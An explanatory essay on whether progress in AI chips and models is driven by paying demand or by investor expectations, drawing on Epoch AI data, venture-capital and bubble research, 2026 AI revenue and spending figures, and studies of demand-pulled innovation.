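# Demand, hype and investment as drivers of progress in chips and AI models

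## The question and the measures it turns on

Computer chips have been getting faster and cheaper for more than sixty years, and artificial intelligence (AI) models have improved along with them. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on chips, so a company that can afford more operations can usually train a better model. Both industries now spend very large sums, which come partly from people who pay for AI products today and partly from investors who expect many more people to pay later. Economists, forecasters and people who want to slow AI down disagree about how much of the improvement depends on this money, and therefore about what would happen to chips and models if spending fell.

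An exchange on the internet forum LessWrong covers most of the dispute. *Against Argument from Overhang Risk*, a post written in August 2023 and published later, argues that a temporary ban on training the largest AI models would reduce AI companies' demand for chips. The writer expects this to cut chip research, investment in chip factories and chip output. A commenter replied that if Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, released three more generations during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computation at the end of the pause as at the start. The writer asked whether Nvidia really plans its products without regard to expected sales. The commenter answered that Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers, and that AI companies would still need chips to run their existing models.

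The figure of 64 is much too high for three years. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, or 3.3-fold over three years. A 3.3-fold gain would still matter if it happened regardless of how much AI companies spent.

A reader of the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, stated that view most plainly, writing that computation "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI". Economists call such improvement exogenous, meaning that it would come with time regardless of how much anyone spends on the product or how many units anyone makes. The commenter on LessWrong was making a weaker claim, because if gamers and users of existing models keep chip research going, their spending is still driving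 the progress.

Rakesh Kumar, who teaches computer engineering at the University of Illinois, takes the opposite side in *AI helped save the chip industry* (2025). New manufacturing processes cost billions of dollars and new plants tens of billions, he writes, and customers outside AI do not want to pay for the resulting chips. If AI disappoints, he argues, advanced chipmaking will become unsustainable unless the industry finds another reason for people to pay. He cited reports that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google were cutting back orders. But the world installed 2.7 times as much computing capacity for AI in 2025 as in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Kumar's argument about who pays for advanced factories does not depend on those reports.

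Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of AI and the economy, has the same idea as an equation. Let H be the computation that a dollar of hardware can perform in a year, and I the money that goes into hardware research. Then

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where θ sets how effective research is, φ sets whether improvements get harder (if positive) or easier (if negative) as H rises, and λ sets how much extra progress extra money brings. With I at zero, growth is zero. Epoch AI took this form from the economics of growth and assumed it, so the model is a clear statement of one side's view and no evidence for it.

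### How a chip comes about

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design chips and sell the finished product, but own no factories. Manufacturers such as TSMC, in Taiwan, produce the circuits on silicon wafers in plants called fabs. A few firms, including Intel, do both. Equipment makers supply the fabs with machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for projecting a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) describes TSMC and ASML as bottlenecks in advanced manufacturing. The final buyer is often a cloud company, which puts the chips in a data centre and rents out their use.

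Money passes from the buyer to the chip designer, then to the manufacturer and the makers of its equipment, and each of these companies spends part of its revenue on research. Few manufacturers can afford to build a chip factory, or fab. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay that its author has since updated, puts the cost of a fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and reports that in about 2015 TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion. Twenty companies could make chips of the generation that the industry labels 130 nanometres, but only five could make those of the 22- and 20-nanometre generation a decade or so later.

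Design is also slow. According to Gwern, hundreds of engineers worked on Intel's Pentium 4 processor for five years. A chip on sale today therefore comes from budgets that companies set years ago, and several more generations could appear on schedule after a collapse in spending. Good chips in the first two or three years after a crash would be very weak evidence about whether progress needs the money.

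Two rules of thumb recur in the argument. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's work) on a chip doubles about every two years, though many writers use the name for any steady improvement with time. Wright's law, or the experience curve, is the rule that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If production stopped for five years, progress would continue at its usual pace under the first rule but stop under the second.

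### Money from customers and money from expectations

Progress is demand-driven when the money behind it is what users pay, or are firmly expected to pay, for the product now. It is hype-driven when investors provide the money because they expect revenue that does not yet exist. Here, "hype" does not imply that the investors are wrong. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much capital while companies are installing it, as happened in the dot-com boom.

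A cloud company might spend $10 billion on a data centre. That order of magnitude is realistic, since a single moderate-to-large centre now holds AI chips worth billions (Kumar, 2026, *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*). If customers with profitable businesses have already signed contracts that cover the whole cost, the purchase is demand-driven. It is hype-driven if nobody has signed anything and the company hopes that users will turn up. The building, the chips and the payment to Nvidia are the same in both cases.

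Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose contracts cover $6 billion of the $10 billion, and the customer who signed them is an AI start-up whose own users pay only half of what it owes, with investors supplying the rest. Then $3 billion of the data centre depends on paying users and $7 billion on expectations, although the cloud company's accounts show 60% of the cost under contract. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Such contracts give its suppliers some protection if sentiment worsens, but they do not show how much of the rent comes from ChatGPT users.

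People in the industry and their critics disagree about how much of the spending on AI reflects real demand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that demand for AI is structural rather than speculative, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. The same article points to circular financing, in which suppliers and customers fund one another's purchases, and compares it to similar arrangements among technology companies in the late 1990s. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* takes a middle position. It says that the leading AI companies already have substantial revenue, unlike many firms of the dot-com era, but that the extraordinary gains many investors expect are not assured. All of this is compatible with users paying for part of the boom. The smaller their share, the more spending could disappear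 if investors changed their minds.

### Four things that go by the name of hardware progress

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit area of silicon. Chip performance is how much computation one chip can do, usually measured in operations per second. Price-performance is computation per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it as operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar of a chip's price. The total stock of computing power is the combined performance of all chips in use. An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. It starts with a thousand chips in the world, none of which wears out.

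| | Density (million transistors per mm²) | Performance of the chip on sale (trillion operations per second) | Price | Price-performance (billion operations per second per dollar) | Total stock (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | $10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| A chip twice as large at twice the price; 1,000 sold | 100 | 200 | $20,000 | 10 | 300,000 |
| The old chip at half price; 1,000 more sold | 100 | 100 | $5,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
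| A denser chip at the old price; none sold | 200 | 200 | $10,000 | 20 | 100,000 |

The larger chip doubles performance and triples the stock, while density and price-performance don't change. The price cut doubles price-performance without any engineering. This could also happen in a slump. Nvidia's chips carry a relatively high profit margin, as Epoch AI notes, and a company that loses customers may accept a lower one, so computation could become cheaper for a while because demand had fallen. The denser chip in the last row is a real advance, but it adds nothing to the world's computing power until somebody buys it.

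Gordon Moore's original 1965 statement of Moore's law concerned chips at the lowest price per transistor. According to Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* (around 2023), which draws on figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since, while density has kept increasing. Whether Moore's law still held when the article was published depends on whether the law includes his condition about price.

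AI chips have still become cheaper for the work they do. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 37 times more performance per dollar. Computation can get cheaper even when transistors get more expensive, because designers can arrange the transistors to suit the arithmetic that AI needs.

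Chip performance can be measured in different ways. Our World in Data counts operations on numbers of about seven decimal places, although newer chips often work faster with less precise numbers. Performance also depends on how quickly a chip can fetch numbers from memory. According to Asterisk, peak operations per second rose 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the speed of the main type of memory rose only 30-fold. Epoch AI has therefore begun to compare chips for running trained models by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their arithmetic.

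Writers on AI most often confuse price-performance with the stock of computing capacity. The capacity that the world adds in a year equals the dollars it spends on chips multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. If new installations grew by a factor of 2.7 in 2025 and price-performance rose by its average 49%, spending must have grown by a factor of about 1.8. This estimate is rough because price-performance jumps with each new generation of chips, but it shows that most of the growth in new capacity came from bigger budgets. With flat budgets, new capacity would have grown by 49% if price-performance had still improved at the same rate. The two camps disagree about whether it would have.

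### Three things that go by the name of falling investment

Suppose spending on AI chips was $100 billion, $200 billion and $400 billion in three successive years. If it is $500 billion the next year, growth has slowed from 100% to 25%, but spending is still at a record high. If it is $300 billion, spending itself has fallen. If it is $10 billion, spending has nearly stopped. Newspapers could describe any of these as a collapse in AI investment.

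Growth in computing capacity has already slowed. The capacity that the world adds each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates. Each year's additions were still far larger than those of the year before, but slower growth may delay AI models considerably. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, they forecast that models would reach a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability seven years later than the existing trend implies. The delay follows largely from their assumption that better algorithms also depend on spending on computation, for which they offer only limited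 experimental evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of a fall in the level of investment, which companies may sharply reduce if revenue does not appear. Training computation has been growing fivefold a year, and the report forecasts that this growth would then slow substantially. It does not forecast an end to progress, which would depend more on better algorithms. In the invented series, a drop to $300 billion would leave the industry with more than it had two years earlier, when chips were also improving. This comparison makes the industry's position look somewhat better than it would be, because by then companies would have built factories and taken on debts for a market of $400 billion.

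Gwern's essay describes two thought experiments about a near-total stop. If all research ended, manufacturers could cut costs somewhat further in existing factories, but prices would soon level off. If research continued but every fab disappeared, people would have to make chips by hand in small batches, and each new discovery would make a batch more expensive. Nobody expects a fall in share prices to end all research or eliminate every fab. But a weak market could nearly stop one particular product, and a ban on the largest training runs would stop one use of chips while leaving the others alone.

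### Who has asked, and why

Economists of innovation came to the question by asking whether ideas arise on their own or in response to the rewards for having them. Others study the booms that new technologies set off. A Federal Reserve note (2026) models the conditions under which companies in a winner-takes-all race rationally speed up their investment, with the boom and bust in information technology as its main example.

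Forecasters of AI need a figure for the future price of computation. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might match human abilities, treating the price of computation and companies' willingness to spend as separate inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews her forecast and repeats a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that she had assumed a fixed halving time for the price. That assumption expresses the "background fact" view as a number. Her figures for price and spending turned out fairly close, and her large error was in how quickly algorithms would improve. The accuracy of her price figure does little to support a fixed halving time, however, because spending rose throughout the period, which therefore doesn't show whether the price would have fallen without that rise.

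The question has the most practical importance for people who argue about slowing AI. In an early essay on the issue, Gwern argues that changes in Moore's law can affect what software people create, including AI. Gwern also argues that the semiconductor industry is extremely concentrated in a few places, which are highly vulnerable to governments though not to terrorists, and that governments could therefore steer Moore's law by acting on the factories. Gwern was thinking mainly of simulated human brains, which would need huge amounts of computation, but the claim about Moore's law and software applies to any AI that needs that much.

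Moore's law held for sixty years, but Gwern argues that this doesn't show it would be hard to stop, because nobody had seriously tried in that time and governments had helped it along with subsidies. Gwern also considers how it could end without government action, if better factories stopped paying for themselves, and cites some simple economic models that put this between 2015 and 2025. Those years have passed and manufacturers are still building factories. Kumar's explanation is that AI arrived in time and brought buyers who would pay the higher prices.

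## How expectations bring in money before customers do

Most of the buyers Kumar credits with rescuing advanced chipmaking were cloud companies and AI developers. They spent shareholders' money, borrowed money and profits from older businesses without waiting for users to pay, because they expected AI to earn much more later.

### From a promise to the next round of money

The cycle usually starts with a promise, for instance that a company's software will soon do an accountant's work. Journalists, consultants and rival companies repeat the promise and attach large numbers to it. *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, an essay by Widder and Hicks from about 2024, gives examples. The consultancy McKinsey estimated gains of $2.6 to $4.4 trillion from AI that generates text and images, though Widder and Hicks point out that McKinsey also sells advice on AI. The bank Morgan Stanley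 wrote of a $6 trillion opportunity. Share prices rose at companies that mentioned AI when presenting their earnings.

Attention brings investors. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies that are not yet on the stock market, in the hope that a few will become very valuable. The more highly investors value a company, the smaller the stake it must give up to raise the same amount. To raise $1 billion, a company worth $4 billion beforehand must give investors a fifth of its shares, while a company worth $19 billion beforehand gives them only a twentieth. Companies use the money to hire engineers, whom they often pay partly in shares, and to rent or build computing capacity.

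A year or two after raising money, a young company needs more and has to show results. If it has few customers, it can show technical results instead of sales, so it may raise several rounds of funding on expectations. If the results impress investors, they pay a higher price for its shares and the company repeats the cycle on a larger scale. If they don't, it raises less or nothing, and may have to abandon research that was going well.

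A company whose product doesn't work yet can't pay for research out of sales, as a profitable company can. It can seldom borrow either, because a bank can't seize and resell a half-finished idea. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that better-developed credit markets modestly increase investment in buildings and equipment but have no effect on research, which depends on companies being able to sell shares. The same division probably applies to AI, because a lender can repossess a data centre, but an unfinished model is poor security for a loan.

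Capital can also leave much faster than engineers. A shareholder can sell in seconds, and a fund can turn down the next funding round at one meeting. Engineers have spent years learning specialised skills, may lose shares if they resign early, and can keep working while their employer has cash. A collapse therefore appears first as a fall in new deals, while existing companies may carry on for some time.

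### Why novel companies need hot markets

Many start-ups may fail in a boom because investors were careless or because they backed riskier companies. If they backed riskier companies, the successes should also be larger. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, used this difference to test the two explanations. They followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004 until the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that received their first venture money in the same quarter.

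Start-ups funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those funded in a fairly quiet one (the 25th). Among companies that reached the stock market, those funded in the busier quarter were worth $54 million more on the first day, after adjusting for industry, revenue, money raised and year of listing. The pattern also held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out start-ups funded in 1998–2000, at the height of the internet bubble.

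On simple averages, start-ups funded in busy quarters were less likely to list but were worth more when they did. Of those funded in the busier half of quarters, 10% eventually listed, at an average value of $376 million. Of those funded in the quieter half, 13% listed, at an average of $200 million. That is about $38 million of listed value for every start-up funded in a busy quarter and $26 million for every one funded in a quiet quarter. These averages ignore acquisitions and the larger sums that investors put in during busy quarters, so they don't prove that start-ups funded in booms are better investments, but they do make it hard to argue that booms only add bad companies.

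The successful companies from busy quarters also filed more patents in their first three years, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured patents only for companies that later went public, so their results do not show how much the failed companies invented.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested whether investors took more risk because money was abundant or because more risky technologies happened to be available. They looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds acquire established companies, largely with debt, and have little interest in new technology. However, pension funds and university endowments often set one budget for buyouts and venture capital together, so venture funds tend to receive more when buyout funds do. When they used only the variation in venture funding linked to buyout fundraising, the effects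 were larger. The result would be misleading if general optimism both increased buyout fundraising and later led to riskier technology, but it is fairly good evidence that abundant money changes what investors choose. The same investors took bigger risks in hot markets than at other times, and the experienced ones had the larger successes. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets, investors fund everything they would have funded anyway and add more radical projects.

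Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain this in a separate theoretical paper through financing risk, the danger that a promising company will find nobody to fund its next stage. Suppose a novel start-up needs $2 million for a test that has a 10% chance of success. If the test succeeds, another $20 million will turn it into a company worth $200 million. An investor who is certain that the $20 million will be available expects to gain 10% of $180 million, minus $2 million, or $16 million. If there is only an even chance of raising the $20 million, the expected gain falls to $7 million. A conventional start-up that needs $2 million once, and has an 80% chance of being worth $15 million, has an expected gain of $10 million in both cases. With the same two technologies to choose from, the investor would therefore pick the novel company when later funding is certain and the conventional one when the chance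 of it is even.

The investor could supply the full $22 million at the start, but could then not stop after a failed test. If the company spends all of the money, the expected loss is $2 million. This is why Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that extremely novel technologies may need hot markets to survive their early years.

### From share prices to research budgets

These effects matter more if venture-funded companies do a large share of a country's research. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, estimated how research spending at American high-technology companies responded to their cash flow and to the money they raised by issuing shares. Both had significant effects at young companies but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the 1990s boom in American research spending.

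The difference between young and mature companies suggests that new scientific opportunities alone did not cause the boom. If they had, mature companies should have responded too, and their research should also have followed any finance that came with the opportunities. However, "can explain" is weaker than "caused", since a young company's share price rises partly because its research is promising. The finding is also about research spending, which may grow much faster than useful results.

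In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when venture money becomes scarce, by matching venture deals to 2.68 million American patents issued between 1976 and 2017. In normal times, patents from early-stage venture-backed companies were about two percentage points more likely than other companies' patents to be among the 1% most cited. In recessions this advantage halved to about one point, and the early-stage companies' patents also drew on a narrower range of fields and had weaker links to basic science. Later-stage companies showed no such decline.

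The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed. When covid-19 arrived, early-stage deals fell within weeks. In the four months after 4 March 2020, investors made 34% fewer of them a week than in the previous five months.

Howell and colleagues found that investors chose less inventive companies in a recession, but found no sign that individual companies became less inventive. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession kept up the quality of their patents, as expected if people keep doing good work until the cash runs out. Investors also turned to companies they already owned. A later version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces most of the effect to start-up hubs, where funds shifted towards companies closer to making a profit.

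For AI, this suggests that a moderate downturn would hurt small companies with unusual ideas before it hurt the large developers, which can turn to existing investors. This inference is tentative, because no late-stage company in these data needed nearly as much money as a leading AI developer needs now.

Older evidence is more reassuring about quality. *Crisis Innovation* compares American regions that suffered more or less financial distress in the Great Depression. In badly hit regions, patenting by technological entrepreneurs fell quickly and stayed low. But the total number of later citations to their patents did not observably change, which suggests that most of the lost patents were minor. Those entrepreneurs worked before the modern venture capital industry existed, so Howell and colleagues' results are probably a better guide for AI start-ups.

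### When prices run ahead of results

Investors may still misprice what extra research money produces. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, studied more than a million patents and compared share prices with later profits. They counted an industry as being in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points in that time, and risen by more than 50% over five years. They found 74 such industry-years between 1962 and 2017. The definition does not require a crash, so it also includes some booms that later profits justified. Including them should make the effect of real bubbles look smaller than it is.

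Haddad and colleagues measured how far a company's shares moved in the three days after it received a patent. In a bubble, the market value of a patent was about 30% higher than usual, and the value of all the patents a company received in a year was 40% to 50% higher. Profits, sales and productivity over the next five years did not improve to match. Companies did produce about 15% more patents in each technology class, but according to the UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study, citations rose by only 10%.

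A company's new patent normally reduces its rivals' profits and share prices. In past bubbles, it still reduced their profits, but their share prices hardly moved. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among investors about which company will win. Suppose all investors agree that an industry with two companies is worth $100 billion, but half expect the first company to take 80% of that value and half expect the second to. If the investors who favor each company set its share price, the two companies will be worth $160 billion together. Investors can therefore overpay by a wide margin even when they are right about total demand.

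Customers and later inventors may benefit from an investment even when it earns shareholders less than they hoped, so low profits do not prove that society wasted the money. Still, the results mean that a high share price during a boom is weak evidence of how useful an invention will be.

### What a bubble leaves behind

Several writers think the benefits of a boom justify the waste. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez divides each technological revolution into two periods. In the first, financiers pour money into the new technology, usually until a crash. In the second, companies spread it through the economy, using the infrastructure the boom paid for. William Janeway, a venture investor and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can calculate the return on a really new technology in advance,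 so cautious investors would never fund it. He thinks bubbles do less harm when speculators fund productive assets by buying shares than when banks lend against property.

In *Boom* (2024), Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that shared optimism can be self-fulfilling because it coordinates companies' plans, and Moore's law is one of their examples. A software company will write a program that needs faster chips if it expects those chips to arrive, and a chipmaker will develop them if it expects the software.

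Critics reply that the damage can last longer than the boom. Widder and Hicks report that plans to close coal power plants in the United States slowed by 40%, and that Microsoft's emissions in 2023 were 30% above their 2020 level, mainly because of AI. They also argue that companies rush immature technology into customers' systems so that it will be hard to remove, even if something better comes along. In 2024 they thought the bubble was already deflating, and spending has grown enormously since, but their argument about lasting damage doesn't depend on that timing.

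A boom in one technology can also take money from others. Howell and colleagues cite work by Richard Townsend on venture funds that had invested heavily in information technology before the dot-com crash. After the crash, these funds became more likely to stop funding companies in unrelated fields such as biotechnology, which may have ended some promising medical research.

Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) describe a bubble from the 1690s in *How Speculation Affects the Market and Outcome-Based Values of Innovation*. It began after an English-backed expedition found 34 tons of sunken Spanish treasure. Between 1691 and 1693, inventors registered 17 patents for recovering treasure, and new companies raised large sums. Their expeditions found only a few cannons, but some historians credit the boom with helping to create England's stock market.

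If investment crashes, much depends on whether people can still use what was built. Railways and optical cables stay useful for decades, but an idle chip soon loses most of its value as newer ones offer more computation for the money. Kumar adds that the advanced technologies in AI processors have few other uses. The buildings, power connections and chip factories should last longer. If a crash slowed the development of new chips, old ones would also keep their value for longer.

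Work on a technology can continue after expectations for it fall. In *What Happens After a Hype?* (2010), Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard studied stationary fuel cells, devices that produce electricity and heat for buildings. Press attention and hopes for quick sales rose around 2000 and then dropped, but companies and researchers kept developing the technology. Ruef and Markard attribute this to people lowering their expectations of particular products while still believing in the broader goal of cleaner, decentralised energy. AI research could also continue after expectations fall, but this is less likely for the largest models, because each new one needs a far bigger budget than a fuel-cell laboratory did.

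### AI revenue against AI spending in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI developers as betting that computing power will remain important, with hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres already announced. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans further. The total overstates these companies' spending on AI because it includes some warehouses and ordinary computing, but it leaves out every other company.

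Revenue figures are less certain. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). In August 2026, The Business Times put it above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). In late September, Axios cited anonymous sources for a figure near $70 billion, which OpenAI has not confirmed (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at more than $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

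Together the two developers would be earning between $105 billion and $135 billion a year, or 14% to 19% of the four companies' planned investment. An annualised figure projects revenue from a recent short period over a whole year, so it is higher than what a growing company has collected.

The comparison overstates the gap, because a data centre bought this year will earn money for several years. If the assets lasted five years on average, the 2026 spending would come to $145 billion a year and the 2025 spending to another $82 billion. The two developers' revenue covers roughly half of this $227 billion, which excludes electricity and staff. Cloud companies also sell AI services and rent computers to many other customers, so the real gap is smaller. On these figures, paying users support a substantial part of the boom, but companies are still spending in the expectation of much more growth.

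Some companies that use AI may also be acting on expectations. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. A company that pays for AI without profiting from it may be right to experiment, but it could cancel quickly in a recession.

Investors expect the growth to continue. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026) that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors had not yet agreed to these terms, which would value OpenAI at 20 times its annual revenue on the higher revenue estimate and about 35 times on the lower one.

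Revenue is hardest to interpret when a supplier finances its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and its share price may rise, even though no user has paid anything. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect exchanged $3 billion of goods for a stake in the developer. That stake may be an excellent investment, but the sale is weak evidence of demand. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its stake.

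The best-known example of a supplier financing its customer is a non-binding letter of intent from September 2025, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Even the full amount, spread over several years, would be modest compared with Nvidia's other sales. Its data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the three months to late July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Unless there is much more supplier finance than this deal, it could therefore account for only a limited part of Nvidia's growth, though it could matter far more to the developers that receive it.

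### A year without outside finance

A simple way to tell solid orders from fragile ones is to ask which would survive a year in which nobody could sell new shares, take out new loans or get money from a supplier. The order book below is for an invented chipmaker with $100 billion of orders.

| Order | Value | Who pays for it | Amount that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company buys chips for its own services | $40 billion | The cloud company, from its profits | $40 billion |
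| A cloud company buys chips to rent to an AI developer | $30 billion | The developer, half from users and half from investors | $15 billion |
| A data-centre company buys chips on credit | $20 billion | Lenders | $0 |
| An AI developer buys chips with the chipmaker's investment | $10 billion | The chipmaker | $0 |

Orders worth $55 billion remain. The loss might come later, because a developer with a large bank balance could pay its rent for the whole year. The test should exclude that cash when measuring demand from users, because it came from investors, but include it when forecasting next year's chip sales. Debt could increase the loss, because a company must repay old loans even if it can't get new ones, and may have to cancel orders that its customers' payments would otherwise have covered.

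The first row is the hardest to judge. A company such as Meta or Alphabet earns large profits from advertising and can buy chips for AI services that have few paying customers. These orders would survive a closed credit market, but they may still depend on the managers' own expectations. How many of the orders continued would depend on whether the managers still believed in AI and how long their shareholders would let them spend the profits on it.

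## How demand raises research spending, and what the spending buys

Spending on chips speeds up progress only if a larger market leads companies to do more research and that research produces better chips. Economists have studied the first step mainly in medicine and energy, and the second in the chip industry.

### From a larger market to more research

In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler argued that people invent mostly for gain, so they invent most in the largest markets. He found that invention and sales rose together and concluded that sales were mainly the cause. Economists call this idea demand-pull. The opposing idea, technology-push, is that inventions arrive when science makes them possible.

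An obvious weakness of Schmookler's evidence is that good inventions also create large markets. Nvidia sells more chips partly because its chips have improved. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg made two further criticisms in a 1979 review of such studies. Many of the studies treated any human need as demand, but people have always needed better medicines, so the need can't explain why a medicine appears in one decade and not another. The studies also neglected how difficult each invention was. A drug that stopped ageing would have an enormous market, but nobody knows how to make one.

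A better test requires a market that grew for reasons unrelated to the quality of its products. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the changes in demand for drugs as American baby boomers aged. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys to calculate the share of its income that each age group spent on each category. They held those shares fixed, so a category's potential market could change only when an age group's population or income changed.

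Suppose young adults spend 0.1% of their income on a type of drug and middle-aged people spend 0.5%. If the young earn $1.5 trillion in total and the middle-aged earn $1 trillion, the potential market is $6.5 billion. When the generation ages, so that the young earn $1 trillion and the middle-aged earn $1.5 trillion, the potential market rises to $8.5 billion, even if no drug has improved.

Acemoglu and Linn compared these potential markets with the drugs that the American regulator approved between 1970 and 2000. When a category's potential market was 1% larger, companies introduced about 4% more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4% to 6%. Other data suggested that actual sales also rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales. Acemoglu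 and Linn point out that the additional drugs may have been less useful than the average one.

The timing suggests that companies acted on forecasts. A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, yet approvals tracked the size of the market at the time of approval or five years later. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies respond to changes they expect 10 to 20 years ahead. Companies can predict the number of 60-year-olds that far in advance because those people are already alive. AI revenue is much harder to predict, so the result is better evidence about research for customers companies firmly expect than about research financed by hype.

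*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) later found a much weaker response. Using newer data and methods, it estimated that a 1% larger expected market brings 0.23% more innovation. On that estimate, doubling the market would produce about 17% more new drugs instead of twice as many. The paper also calculates that each additional drug with a new active ingredient requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue on average. Both studies support demand-pull, but their estimates of its strength differ by a factor of about four.

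Governments can also change how profitable a product will be, sometimes suddenly. Amy Finkelstein, whose work Acemoglu and Linn describe, studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Companies then started significantly more clinical trials of vaccines against the targeted diseases. Because trials take place years before sales, higher expected profits were enough to increase research.

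### More invention, or different invention?

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) examined demand and scientific opportunity together. Higher energy prices make energy-saving inventions more valuable, so he compared prices with American patents from 1970 to 1994. He looked at eleven technologies, according to *Fueling the innovative process*, a study of oil prices and car technology. The technologies included solar energy, fuel cells and heat pumps. To estimate how much useful knowledge inventors had to build on, Popp counted how often later patents cited earlier ones.

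Popp found that high energy prices and good existing knowledge both had strong positive effects on patenting. This answers part of Mowery and Rosenberg's criticism, because he still found an effect of demand after allowing for the state of knowledge. It also supports their point that demand isn't enough, since high energy prices will prompt fewer inventions if earlier inventors have left little to build on.

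However, Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents, and that share can rise when inventors move from other fields. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, also cited by Acemoglu and Linn, found the same kind of shift in air conditioners. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold by the retailer Sears became much cheaper but not much more efficient. From 1980 to 1990, its cost changed little but its efficiency improved considerably. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins attribute the change to higher energy prices.

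The AI boom could have a similar effect on chips. If a chip company moves a thousand engineers from graphics cards for gamers to AI processors, AI processors will improve faster, but the industry will do no more research than before. In an AI slump, the company could move the engineers back. Progress in AI chips would then slow, while other chips might improve faster than they had during the boom.

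### How much research Moore's law takes

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured what companies had to spend to keep Moore's law going. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Nobody has a count of these researchers, so Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world and divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the industry could have employed if it had spent its whole research budget on them. This measure also includes spending on laboratory equipment, and it gives more weight to a highly paid researcher than to a junior one.

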